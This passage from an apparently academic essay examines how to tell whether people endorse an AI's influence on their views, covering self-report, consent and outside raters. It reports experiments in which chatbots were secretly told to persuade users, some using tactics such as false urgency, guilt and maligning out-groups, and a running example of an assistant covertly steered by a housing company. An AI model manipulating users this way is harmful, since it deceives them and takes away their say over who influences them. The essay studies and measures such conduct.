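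They were worse at judging the effect of the AI's tone. Neutral and very confident responses both raised felt influence, to 63.1 and 61.9, from 56.7 for hesitant ones, but only neutral responses made people significantly more likely to switch sides. Among less detailed responses, the very confident tone had a larger estimated effect than the neutral tone on felt influence but a smaller one on belief. Each of these differences is only about twice its standard error, so the results need to be replicated. They would be expected if people assume that a very confident speaker must have influenced them.

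This experiment also made self-report unusually easy, because a mark on the slider showed participants their first rating when they gave their second. They could see how far they had moved and report a number to match. People have no such mark after a month of ordinary conversations with an assistant. The published comparisons are also between averages, so they don't show whether the individuals who moved most were the ones who reported moving most.

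In about one trial in ten, participants misidentified which side the AI had taken. If a researcher asked them whether they accepted its influence, they would answer with the wrong direction in mind.

### The case against self-reported endorsement

Put together, these findings support an argument that ratings of endorsement are often worthless:

1. When a person reports that she endorses a change, she is judging the change and the way it came about.
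2. To judge these, she has to know what changed and what changed it.
3. People often don't know, because they misremember their earlier views and misidentify causes.
4. When they don't know, they tend to supply a plausible story and feel sure of it.
5. Approval of a story that is false is no evidence about whether the real influence was acceptable.
6. So self-reported endorsement is often no evidence that an influence was acceptable.

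The experiments with swapped answers support the claim that people supply stories (4) better than the claim that they don't know what changed them (3), because a participant who misses a swap has failed to spot a false record. The rent-cap user has followed an argument for half an hour and may know that it persuaded her, but she can't see the instruction behind it or what the assistant left out.

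One reply, which has some evidence behind it, is that people notice more swaps than they admit. Wu cites a 2025 study in which people's pupils reacted to swaps they didn't report. In the Argentine experiment, people were less confident in swapped answers than in unswapped ones even when they didn't object. In Wu's own study, nine participants who hadn't objected to any of the four swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

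Participants may have noticed but kept quiet out of politeness, or because they wanted to finish and get paid. Politeness is a weaker explanation for the face-to-face studies, because Hall and colleagues made it easy to object. Participants could say they had misread a question or ticked the wrong end of a scale, and those who objected did so this way. They also had several chances to mention doubts later. By then they had, if anything, a motive to claim they had noticed, because otherwise they would have to admit they had argued against their own opinion.

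People may notice more than they report, but a researcher who collects ratings sees only what they report. The researcher can use an unreported suspicion only if the study also records something that reveals it, such as confidence.

People may know their minds better about things that matter to them. The further a moral rating was from the middle of the scale, the more likely people were to notice its reversal, but they still missed 31% of reversals of the most extreme ratings. Those ratings also moved furthest when reversed, for example from 1 to 9, which should have made the change easier to notice regardless of how strongly the person felt. People who described their moral opinions as strong in general didn't correct more reversals than others, so researchers can't identify reliable respondents just by asking how strongly they feel.

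The reply does help with the job case, since someone who has always wanted to live near her parents would surely object to a form that said the opposite. But an experiment with a sudden swap can't show whether she would notice the same change spread over several weeks. The evidence on preferences is not encouraging either. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) mentions earlier studies in which people came to prefer the option that the experimenter had secretly given them.

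The best reply is that a person doesn't always need to know what changed her (2). Most people can't remember who taught them that the earth goes round the sun, but that doesn't make them worse at judging whether it does. Similarly, the user can look up what happened to construction in cities with rent caps. If the argument is sound, she has good reason to accept her new belief, whatever first drew her to it. This reply defends her judgment of the belief but not of the method or the aim, because she can't approve or disapprove of an instruction that was kept from her.

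The argument also overstates how much ignorance reduces the value of endorsement ratings. Suppose half the participants have no idea what influenced them, and 80% of these say they endorse the change anyway. The other half endorse 90% of acceptable influences and 30% of unacceptable ones, like people under the better proxy in the earlier example. Overall, 85% of participants endorse an acceptable influence and 55% an unacceptable one. An endorsement then raises the probability that the influence was acceptable from 50% to 61%, compared with 75% if everyone knew what influenced them. If nine in ten people have no idea, an endorsement raises the probability to only 52%. Ratings become less informative as more people guess, but researchers can reduce the number who do.

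### Questions people can answer

The questions that hold up best are those for which the researcher can put the relevant facts in front of the person.

| Question to the rent-cap user | What she would have to know | Better approach |
|---|---|---|
| Has your view of the cap changed? | What she used to think | Compare her ratings from before and after |
| Did the assistant change your mind? | What caused the change | Compare people who used it with a randomly chosen group who didn't |
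| Why do you now oppose the cap? | What caused the change | Treat her answer as a list of reasons to check, since it may not explain the change |
| Is this argument against the cap sound? | The argument and the evidence for it | Ask her, and show her what the assistant left out |
| Do you accept being influenced in this way? | What the assistant did and why | Ask her after she has seen the instruction and the transcript |

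A researcher with good records doesn't need her to answer the first two questions, which are about her past, but does need her judgment for the last two.

Disclosure should supply missing facts and also help people notice how they were influenced. Johansson and colleagues studied people who had no reason to be on guard, and had no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps if asked to look for them. A user who has just read the company's instruction is more alert in this way when she rereads the transcript.

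The records have to be accurate, though. Half of the people shown a false answer as their own may defend it, so a clerical error in the user's starting rating could lead her to endorse a change that never happened. Researchers should also ask for her verdict before her reasons, because in the study by Strandberg and colleagues, arguing for an answer made people more likely to keep it.

They could also use the card trick on the endorsement question itself. After the user has said whether she accepts the company's secrecy, the survey could show her the opposite answer as hers and ask her to explain it, then fully debrief her. Hall and colleagues considered using choice blindness to test whether someone has a real attitude at all, but hesitated because their own study would then have implied that half the Swedish population had no real opinion on the main moral controversies of the day. The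 survey could use the test more modestly, to judge how much weight the original answers deserve. If 10% of participants defend a reversed answer, the originals deserve a fair amount of weight, but if 60% do, an endorsement rate of 70% means very little.

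## Consent asked for or imagined beforehand

People often misremember what they used to think or misidentify what changed their minds. Asking them before they are influenced avoids both problems, but they then have to judge the influence from a description.

### Three questions about consent

Prior consent can be actual or hypothetical, and both differ from an informed counterfactual judgment, which comes afterwards.

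| Type of question | Wording in the rent-cap case | Her support when she answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual consent | The company behind this site has told the assistant to argue against the cap. Do you want to start? | 70 | Telling her removes the secrecy |
| Hypothetical consent | Would you agree to talk to an assistant that a company had secretly told to argue for one side? | 70 | Nothing happens if she says yes |
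| Informed counterfactual | Had you known about the instruction, would you have gone on? | 30 | The conversation may have shaped her answer |

Her answers could all differ. She might tell a survey that she would never talk to such an assistant, then start the conversation anyway because she is curious what it will argue. Afterwards she might say she would certainly have gone on, because she now thinks the arguments were good.

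The company can't get her actual consent to this secret instruction, because once she has read it, it is no longer secret. If she then clicks "start", she has agreed to an open attempt to persuade her, which is a different influence. Researchers get around this by asking for more general consent. Participants in the eBook experiment, for example, had agreed to studies involving deception without knowing what the deception would be. The user could likewise agree that some of the assistants she talks to this month will have hidden instructions. That would be real consent, but to a category of influences, some of which she might reject if she saw them.

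### Consent as a limit on paternalism

Much of the philosophical work on these questions concerns paternalism. Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), described it roughly as interfering with a person's liberty for reasons that concern only that person's good. He thought consent was the only acceptable way to determine when such interference is justified.

The clearest case he gives is Odysseus, who orders his men to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him, because he knows the Sirens' song will change what he wants. His men may ignore him even if he says he has changed his mind, since that is the change he wanted to guard against. Similarly, the user in the job case could tell an assistant, before their first conversation, to remind her of her parents and sister whenever she starts leaning towards the distant job.

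Most paternalism lacks such a request. For children, Dworkin appealed to "future-oriented consent", meaning what the child will come to welcome. A parent who restricts a child is betting that the child will later see the restriction as wise, so this consent is a forecast of a delayed re-evaluation. Some philosophers had extended the idea to adults, arguing that interfering with an irrational adult does not oppose his will because it only does what he would do if he were rational. Dworkin rejected this argument because it disguises a real interference with liberty.

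For adults, he asked what protections fully rational people would accept against their own ignorance and weakness, as a kind of insurance. They might accept a compulsory waiting period before an irreversible decision. But he acknowledged that such an agreement could give the authorities almost unlimited power, so he put a heavy burden of proof on them and required them to use the least restrictive means. He also warned that an argument about what rational people would accept can be a disguised argument about values.

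The housing company could not use this defence, because its instructions to the assistant weren't meant to benefit the user. The defence would be stronger for an assistant that quietly slowed down a user about to sign a ten-year lease at two in the morning.

VanDeVeer's *Paternalistic Intervention* (1986) develops a theory of paternalism that respects autonomy and uses a more personal version of the hypothetical question. Under his principle of hypothetical individualized consent, the question is roughly whether this particular person would validly consent if she knew the relevant circumstances and nothing substantially impaired her normal ability to deliberate. This matters for people with unusual values. Dworkin found it hard to say what his test implies for a Christian Scientist who would rather die than accept a blood transfusion. VanDeVeer's principle gives weight to what that patient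 would choose, even if most people would choose differently. A panel of experts could try to apply Dworkin's test without meeting the user, but applying VanDeVeer's requires evidence about her.

VanDeVeer's earlier article, *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979), discusses Rosemary Carter's view that consent can justify interference whether it comes before or after. On Carter's view, a disposition to consent once asked or given a relevant piece of information can even be enough. An informed counterfactual question is meant to detect this disposition.

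### Why hypothetical consent doesn't bind

A person who would have agreed to something has not actually agreed to it, and Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares hypothetical consent to hypothetical water, which does nothing for a thirsty person. He also describes a less obvious objection, that hypothetical consent adds no justification of its own. An unconscious patient would consent to a transfusion because she wants to live and carry on with the people and projects she cares about. Those reasons already seem to justify the transfusion, without any appeal to what she would have consented to.

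Enoch replies that respecting autonomy involves two separate concerns. One is nonalienation, meaning that a person can live by her own deep commitments. The other is sovereignty, meaning that she has the last word on certain matters.

Hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation. If an unconscious patient is a committed Christian Scientist, her doctor has some reason to withhold a transfusion even though he thinks her religion is false. Any other deep commitment that would have led her to refuse would give him the same reason. Her hypothetical refusal matters because it reflects a commitment of her own.

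Hypothetical consent can't serve sovereignty. Enoch imagines asking his daughter for the salt, and she withholds it out of concern for his health. If it is his decision whether to have salt, it doesn't matter what he would have decided under better conditions.

The user may care most about her city having enough homes. If she does, and rent caps discourage building, the assistant steered her towards a view that fits her commitments. But the company still took away some of her say over who could try to influence her vote. Enoch thinks sovereignty is especially important in politics, which makes hypothetical consent a poor excuse for the company.

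The objection is less damaging to hypothetical consent used as a measurement. A proxy only has to provide evidence of endorsement, and Enoch accepts that hypothetical consent can sometimes do that. If 90% of users say they would agree to a technique, the company has evidence of what people accept, but none of those users has given it permission to use the technique.

### Changes that people can't evaluate in advance

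Even an honest and well-informed person may be unable to say whether she would accept a large change in her preferences. L. A. Paul argued this in a 2014 book that she summarizes in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019). Her example is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted it love their new lives, but they say nobody can understand what it is like without becoming one.

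For Paul, a transformative experience teaches a person something she could learn only by having the experience, and it changes what she cares about most. Having a first child can do both. If her choice depends on what her new life would be like, she lacks the information she needs to make it. Asking people who have already changed doesn't fully solve the problem, because the change may have altered their desires. Paul gives the example of people who become vampires and are enthusiastic about it, possibly because the bite made them so.

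The rent-cap case is not transformative, since a supporter of the cap can easily imagine opposing it, but the job case might be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* describes how love can transform someone through many small steps, such as a coffee and then a dinner, none of which is transformative by itself. Several weeks of conversations could work the same way. If a researcher asked for the user's consent each evening, the user might say yes every time without considering whether she wanted to end up caring less about her family.

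Paul's argument applies only to choices that depend on what the result would be like. The user doesn't need to know how she would feel afterwards to refuse to let a recruiter secretly influence her. Prior consent is therefore a better guide to whether she accepts the method and the aim than to whether she would accept the new preference.

Richard Pettigrew replied to Paul in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats ignorance of what an experience will be like as ordinary uncertainty, so a person can assign probabilities to the ways she might come to value it. To handle changes in her values, he proposes that she judge each possible future by a weighted average of how much her past, present and future selves in that future would value it.

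Suppose that, on a common scale, the user's past and present selves would rate having the conversations and taking the distant job at 30, while her changed future self would rate it at 80. All her selves would rate avoiding the conversations and staying near her family at 70. The distant job scores higher only if her future self gets more than 80% of the weight. But if the recruiter can make her future self enthusiastic enough to rate it at 100, just over 57% is enough. The method therefore needs a reason to give less weight to a future self that someone else has manufactured. Giving all the weight to her present self would avoid the problem, but it would also lock her into her current values.

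### Which techniques people approve of

The largest body of survey evidence concerns nudges, policies that steer people while leaving them free to choose otherwise. Reisch and Sunstein (2016), in *Do Europeans like nudges?*, surveyed about 7,000 people in six countries on whether they approved of 15 government interventions, most of them nudges. Such approval is weaker than hypothetical consent, because respondents were judging a policy for everyone and could approve of a nudge they thought other people needed.

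Five of the interventions help to separate the goal from the technique. The averages below give each country equal weight.

| Intervention | Average approval | Range across the six countries |
|---|---|---|
| Cinemas must show public education messages against smoking and overeating | 58% | 35–77% |
| Cinemas must show subliminal advertisements against smoking and overeating | 41% | 25–54% |
| Large electricity providers must enrol customers in green energy unless they opt out | 64% | 55–74% |
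| Airlines must charge passengers about €10 to offset carbon emissions unless they opt out | 36% | 18–46% |
| Tax returns include a €50 donation to the Red Cross or another good cause unless people opt out | 29% | 14–48% |

The two cinema policies have the same goal, but approval is 17 points lower when the messages are subliminal. The green-energy and Red Cross policies both rely on people not opting out, but approval differs by about 35 points. The goal made a bigger difference than the technique in all six countries, though only barely in France. Reisch and Sunstein similarly conclude from the full set of policies that people care most about a nudge's goal.

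The airline charge has an environmental goal and an opt-out, like the green-energy policy, but its approval is 28 points lower. Reisch and Sunstein suggest that people object to the government taking their money without their explicit consent. If so, approval depends on what people stand to lose as well as on the goal and the technique.

Approval also depends on who is doing the influencing. Reisch and Sunstein cite an experiment by Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers in which people's general views about nudging shifted according to which leaders or parties supported the examples. *Trusting nudges*, a survey in five countries in 2017 and 2018, found that people who trusted public institutions more were more likely to approve of nudges. People's approval of a technique used by a trusted health ministry is therefore weak evidence that they would accept it from a housing company.

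About four in ten people approved even of subliminal advertising, which Reisch and Sunstein treat as a defining example of manipulation, when its purpose was to improve health. A researcher who asks only about appealing goals could conclude that people accept almost any technique. To avoid this, she could vary the goal and the technique separately, asking some people about an assistant that argues openly for the rent cap, others about one that does so secretly, and the rest about the same two assistants arguing against it. If supporters of the cap accept secret persuasion only when it favours the cap, their consent mostly reflects agreement with the conclusion.

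### What happens when people have notice

The most direct recent evidence on advance notice of AI persuasion comes from *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), an experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot ran on gpt-5.6-terra, a recent OpenAI model, with instructions to persuade people using facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal.

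The researchers varied only what participants saw around the chat window. One group of 509 saw no notice. A second group of 494 saw a card and a banner identifying the chatbot as an AI. The remaining 497 also read on the card that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion and not to tell them it was doing so. The card included the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its main instructions.

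Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the disclosure of intent. People learned almost nothing new from the label, since 98% of those who saw no label also knew they had talked to an AI. The disclosure of intent roughly halved the rise in support, and it reduced the estimated rise for all 60 policies. In the eBook experiment, by contrast, labels and a warning made no significant difference to sponsored choices.

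This partly answers the informed counterfactual question for a group. People who read the instructions moved about half as far as the others. Because the researchers assigned people at random, the others would, on average, have moved that much less had they known. If the same proportion held for the rent-cap user, her support would have fallen from 70 to about 50. But the counterfactual question is whether she would have continued the conversation, and this result only concerns what she would have believed.

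Almost everyone in the experiment went on to the chat. Of the 1,025 people who reached one of the cards, 15 quit before the chat began, 10 after seeing the disclosure of intent and 5 after seeing only the label. People who had read the chatbot's instructions wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no notice (3.4 compared with 3.0). They rated the campaign's methods as less acceptable (about 4.5 on a 7-point scale, compared with about 4.9), but their average was still above the midpoint of 4.

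These participants resisted the chatbot, by arguing back or discounting what it said, but did not refuse to talk to it. People can consent to an influence and still resist it, as when someone goes to hear a politician she dislikes in order to challenge him. Participants who knew the chatbot's intent reported looking for flaws in its arguments more often, and 15.5% of them explicitly disagreed with it in the chat, compared with 7.1% of those who saw no notice. Their anger did not rise significantly. The halved effect does not show that half of the participants withheld consent or, since people can overcorrect, that half of the original change was unacceptable.

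However, staying in the conversation is weak evidence of consent. Participants were there for pay, the study offered them no other task, and they had to complete two rounds of chat before they could continue. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that in a real campaign people could ignore the chatbot or leave sooner. About a fifth of those who saw the disclosure of intent also failed to recall it correctly at the end, so some of them may have carried on without taking it in. Because the card revealed the aim, the method and the secrecy together, the experiment can't show which of the three bothered participants.

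A study of refusal would give people a real alternative, such as an even-handed assistant for the same payment. Suppose 10% of people choose the alternative after seeing only an AI label, and 35% choose it after reading the assistant's instructions to persuade. The instructions would then have put off about 25% of people. Researchers could also use this result to check informed counterfactual judgments. Another randomly chosen group would talk to the persuasive assistant without notice, then read its instructions and say whether they would have gone on had they seen them first. If 85% said yes, but only 65% of those who read the instructions beforehand went on, the answers given afterwards would be too favourable by 20 percentage points.

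### Preferences about how preferences change

A user can also state in advance what kinds of change she would welcome. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish two kinds of preference that matter here. Meta-preferences are preferences about which preferences to have, like the second-order desires in Frankfurt's theory. Preference-change preferences are about how one's preferences form. (Some people use "meta-preference" for both.)

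The two can conflict. The user in the job case may have wished for years that she depended less on her family, and so have a meta-preference for the change the recruiter brings about. She may still object to the recruiter doing it in secret. If researchers ask only whether she would like to care less about living near her parents, she will say yes, and they will miss her objection to the method.

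Franklin and colleagues also question the common idea that a person's real interests are what she would want if she were calm, well informed and free from pressure. Those conditions themselves reflect meta-preferences, and some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. The same problem affects the informed counterfactual question. The user might say she would have done one thing had she known the facts, and another had she also slept on it. A researcher could ask her beforehand which answer should count.

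She could also write down standing rules, such as "change my mind with arguments I can check" and "tell me who is paying". Researchers could then check the transcripts against her rules without asking her to approve each conversation. But Franklin and colleagues caution that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so a rule she wrote in passing may deserve less weight than something she wants badly now.

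### How much detail to give

Any rule or consent form has to describe influences in general terms, and people may discover that they had something else in mind. The notice in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment promised "facts, evidence, data points, and expert opinions". Most people who agree to that probably assume the facts will be true. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report that in earlier experiments with the same kind of prompt, only 62% of claims by a 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Someone could agree to persuasion by evidence because it sounds safer and be given more false claims.

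More detail makes consent more specific, but it can also spoil a legitimate technique. Suppose a student asks an assistant to make her better at spotting weak arguments, and the assistant plans to slip a few into its explanations. If it tells her beforehand which ones are weak, she has nothing left to find. She can still agree to let the assistant mislead her sometimes, provided it does so only in practice sessions and reveals every error at the end.

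For influences like these, researchers could ask for general consent at the start and show people the details afterwards. They would then ask people whether the influence was within what they had agreed to, and ask separately whether they liked the result. If 30% say the influence went beyond what they had agreed to, the original description was too vague for that technique, even if everyone signed it.

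## Judgments by people who were not influenced

Researchers can ask a third party to read the transcript of a conversation and assess the influence, instead of asking the person affected before or after it. The assessor is judging something that happened to someone else, and the value of that judgment depends on what researchers ask.

### Three questions for an outsider

Suppose researchers show outsiders the rent-cap conversation along with the housing company's instruction. They could ask any of these questions:

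| Question | What the answer depends on | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Did the assistant use manipulative tactics? | The transcript and a definition of manipulation | How the assistant behaved |
| Was this a legitimate way to influence a voter? | The outsider's own moral and political standards | What outsiders approve of |
| Would the user accept the change and how it came about, if she knew all this? | The user's values | Her endorsement |

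An outsider's judgment of a conversation can differ from the user's own. A smoker might ask an assistant to make him feel guilty about every cigarette. Appeals to guilt appear on researchers' lists of manipulative tactics, so a careful rater would flag the conversation, even though the smoker asked for the guilt and is grateful for it. In the rent-cap case, an outsider who thinks companies have every right to lobby voters may call the conversation legitimate, while the user is furious about it.

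Outsiders could therefore agree perfectly about tactics or legitimacy and still be wrong about endorsement. Only their judgments of whether the user herself would accept the change are estimates of endorsement, and researchers can check those judgments, at least roughly, by debriefing the user and asking her. However, researchers have mostly asked outside raters about tactics, so the evidence on how well raters agree comes from those studies.

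### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters can agree about most conversations simply because one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose each reads the same 100 conversations and flags the manipulative ones:

| | Rater B flags it | Rater B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags it | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Rater A does not | 5 | 89 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

They agree on 90 conversations. But if each had flagged 6% at random, they would still have agreed on about 89 (0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8872). Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

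kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.8872) ÷ (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The low figure is fair, because rater B flagged only one of the six conversations that rater A flagged. If both had flagged half of the conversations and still agreed on 90, kappa would be 0.80.

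Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can handle missing ratings. It can also count two ratings that are close together as a smaller disagreement than two that are far apart, which helps with rankings and 0–10 scales. For the table above, alpha is about 0.12.

Real data can be even more lopsided. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people gave identical scores 97% of the time on one measure of the quality of medical conversations, yet kappa was −0.01 because nearly every conversation got the same score. With a kappa this low, the scores can't be used to tell good conversations from bad ones in that sample, though the raters may still have been careful. A sample with more bad conversations might give a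 different result.

### How well raters agree about manipulation

Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025), in *But what is your honest answer?*, had three people per question pick the most and least manipulative of three answers from a small language model. One was an ordinary answer. Another came from a prompt telling the model to mislead in a particular way, such as by inventing a deadline. The third came from the same prompt plus a steering vector, an adjustment to the model's internal activity that made it more honest.

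The raters' agreement on single choices was close to chance, with alphas between −0.06 and 0.04. For the full ranking, alpha was 0.23 in the nine categories of manipulation that the researchers kept. The raters still did better than guessing, since 72% of ratings across all 13 original categories put the misleading answer above the ordinary one. If two raters each did this independently, with the same 72% chance on every question, they would agree on about 60% of questions. The actual raters agreed on 59%. Together they could tell that misleading prompts produce more manipulative answers, but one rater's verdict on an answer did little to predict another's.

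This is good enough for comparing two assistants across hundreds of conversations, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether the rent-cap user's conversation was acceptable.

*SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) got better agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43. Five trained students read 220 dialogues from the reality show *Survivor* and said whether each contained any elements of mental manipulation. They found anger and shaming fairly easy to label, but struggled with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. The speakers were competing to eliminate one another, and about half of the dialogues were manipulative, so chance agreement was much lower than it would be for everyday chatbot conversations.

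*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) asked for much finer judgments. Fourteen annotators and an AI judge scored 1,680 dialogues from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies. Some annotators' totals ranged from 0 to 120, while the AI judge's mostly fell between 20 and 40. After the researchers put every annotator's scores on a common scale, the correlation between human and AI scores was 0.46.

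Yue and colleagues take this correlation as strong evidence that the judge is reliable, citing a very small p-value. With 1,680 dialogues, though, the p-value shows only that the correlation isn't zero. Squaring 0.46 gives 0.21, so each set of scores accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. Correlation also ignores differences in level, so if one rater scored every dialogue 40 points higher than another, their scores would still correlate perfectly.

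*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports much higher figures, with kappas of 0.81 to 0.94 among three authors who labelled 299 AI responses for inappropriate agreement with the user. But the three discussed their disagreements and finalized their labels before the kappas were calculated, so the figures partly reflect agreement reached through discussion.

| Study | Who judged | What they judged | Agreement |
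|---|---|---|---|
| Eshuijs and colleagues | Three online raters per question | Which of three AI answers was most or least manipulative | Alpha near 0 for single choices, 0.23 for rankings |
| Khanna and colleagues | Five trained students | Whether a dialogue between people was manipulative | Fleiss' kappa 0.43 |
| Yue and colleagues | Trained annotators and an AI judge | Strength of 15 strategies in a dialogue with a simulated user | Correlation 0.46 |
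| *From Preference Data to Personalization* | Three authors, after discussion | Whether an AI response agreed inappropriately | Kappa 0.81–0.94 |

The numbers in the last column are not a sound basis for ranking these studies. The statistics measure different things, and kappa and alpha depend on how common manipulation is in the sample. Judging a short answer is also a different task from judging a whole dialogue. In CogManip, the judges also saw the model's private reasoning, which users do not see and which can reveal a plan hidden from them in the visible text.

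Raters also sometimes agree that something is wrong but label it differently. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), two undergraduates graded 56 chatbot conversations turn by turn. In some of their disagreements, both had marked overlapping text but given it different names, for example "harmful advice" and "delusion reinforcement". If they had been asked only whether something was wrong, those cases would have counted as agreement.

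### Tactics and their effects

If manipulative tactics reliably changed people's minds, raters who spotted them would at least know which conversations put someone's views most at risk. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the largest test of this. Its 10,101 participants, in the UK, the US and India, considered a question about public policy, investment or health supplements. About a third read information cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to push them towards one option. It was also instructed to use specific manipulative tactics with half of this group and not to deceive the other half.

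The researchers measured manipulative behaviour and its effect separately. An AI judge counted how many of the model's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency and maligning an out-group. It scored only the policy conversations, because the researchers had not checked its accuracy on the others. To measure the effect, they recorded changes in people's ratings and whether people then acted on their new views, for example by signing a petition.

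| Policy experiments | Replies with a cue | Switched sides | View grew much stronger | Signed a petition | Donated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to use manipulative tactics | 30.3% | about 49% | 56% | 40% | 15% |
| Given only the hidden goal | 8.8% | 46% | 55% | 39% | 15% |
| Information cards | – | 31% | 47% | 34% | 12% |

(The figures for switching sides cover only people who began on the other side, and those for stronger views cover people who began neutral or already leaned the model's way. The petitions and charities were invented.)

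When the model was instructed to manipulate, the share of its replies with cues more than tripled, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly. A modest effect is still possible, since the 3 or 4 point difference in the rate of switching sides has a margin of error of about 6 points. But the model had most of its advantage over the cards even without the extra cues.

The results outside policy were more mixed. In finance and health, the same instruction to manipulate had a significantly larger effect than the goal alone on three of eight outcomes. In health, for example, 55% of people switched to the other supplement when the model was instructed to manipulate, compared with 41% when it was given only the goal. There are no cue counts for those conversations, so it is unclear whether the cues caused the difference.

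Akbulut and colleagues also found that policy conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to change people less, while those that maligned an out-group or cast doubt on people's sources of information tended to change them more. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons. A model may also appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting, in which case the resistance would explain both the appeal and the smaller change.

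CogManip appears to contradict this, with a correlation of −0.89 between a model's manipulation score and users' resistance. However, another language model simulated its users, instructed to waver 30–60% of the time when the assistant targeted the simulated user's weaknesses. The same AI judge scored both the manipulation and the resistance. CogManip's result is therefore much weaker evidence about people than DeepMind's.

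A rater who counts cues is therefore measuring the AI's conduct. The count is a poor guide to how much a conversation about policy changed someone, and it doesn't show whether she would accept the change. Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as a harm even when it fails, because it disrespects a person's ability to reason. Someone who holds that view has good reason to count cues anyway.

### What outsiders can see

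DeepMind's results also give a good reason to use outsiders. Before the debriefing, people in the policy experiments rated the chatbot's helpfulness on a 5-point scale. The average was 4.24 when it was instructed to manipulate and 4.25 when it wasn't. They rated the manipulative version slightly less balanced, at 3.50 compared with 3.70. These differences are small, given that the manipulative version used manipulative cues in more than three times as many replies. An outsider with the transcript and a list of definitions could notice cues that people in the conversation mostly overlooked.

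An outsider also has less reason to defend the result. The rent-cap user may not want to admit that a housing company fooled her, and the company would like to hear that she is happy. A paid rater with no connection to the city has neither motive. The rater can read the hidden instruction that precedes the first message and compare the conversation with fifty others in which the assistant argued for something else.

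The main advantage of outside raters is that the assistant hasn't already persuaded them, but reading the transcript may do so. They see the same arguments that moved the user from 70 to 30, all at once. Researchers can check for this by asking raters for their own opinion of the rent cap before and after reading. If raters' support for the cap falls by 15 points on average, they are no longer entirely outsiders, and their verdicts may have become more favourable for the same reason the user's did.

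### What outsiders get wrong

The rater doesn't know what matters to the user. In the job case, the transcripts show that the user came to care less about living near her parents and sister. One rater may see a recruiter wearing down a loving daughter, and another may see someone finally escaping a stifling family. The user could say which is closer to the truth, but the conversations may not show it.

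Raters may also judge the influence by how things turned out. If they know that the user's support fell by 40 points, ordinary sentences in the transcript start to look like the cause. They would read the same sentences more charitably if her support had ended at 68. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once one knows it. It can also work in the assistant's favour. A rater who knows that the cap passed and construction collapsed may judge the company much more leniently.

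Disagreement with the conclusion is harder to remove. A tenants' organizer will probably find more manipulation in arguments against a rent cap than a landlord will. Both can point to real features of the text, because nearly any persuasive conversation contains some emphasis or omission that a reader could object to.

Finally, people tend to believe that others are more easily influenced than they are themselves. *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (Davison, 1983) gave this tendency its name. It recounts a story Davison had heard from the Second World War, in which Japanese planes dropped leaflets on a unit of Black American soldiers on Iwo Jima, urging them not to fight a white man's war. The unit was withdrawn the next day. Davison knew of no evidence that the leaflets had affected the soldiers, but they seem to have affected the white officers, who feared the soldiers would be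 persuaded.

A rater may similarly think, "I would have seen through this, but she was taken in." The rater treats the user's agreement as a symptom of the influence, when she may have checked the arguments and found them good. The rater could be right, since a 40-point drop is large. But the gap between how people judge themselves and how they judge others could come from overestimating the effect on others, underestimating the effect on oneself, or both. Randomized experiments can help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could give raters the DeepMind conversations, ask what share of people switched sides, and compare the guesses with the actual figures. If raters guess 80% when the answer is 49%, they are overestimating how easily other people are swayed.

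### Better outside judgments

The simplest remedy is to hide the outcome. Raters would read the conversation without the user's final rating or any information about the vote. The user's own messages can still reveal the outcome ("I hadn't thought of that, I'm voting no"), so researchers may have to remove the last few turns. Showing only the assistant's messages would hide more, but it would also hide the questions the assistant was answering. For example, raters couldn't tell whether the user had just asked for a plea to think of one's family, which would change what the plea means.

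Researchers can account for disagreement about the conclusion by having some raters read the original transcript and others read a version that uses the same techniques to support the rent cap. Suppose 60% of the first group call the original manipulative and 35% of the second group say so of the other version. If the two versions are otherwise equally well argued, the 25-point difference comes from the conclusion, not the technique.

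However, raters can be biased even if they flag both versions equally often on average. If supporters of the cap flag the original 70% of the time and the flipped version 30% of the time, and opponents do the reverse, a panel with equal numbers of each will flag both versions 50% of the time. Researchers need to compare the versions separately for each side.

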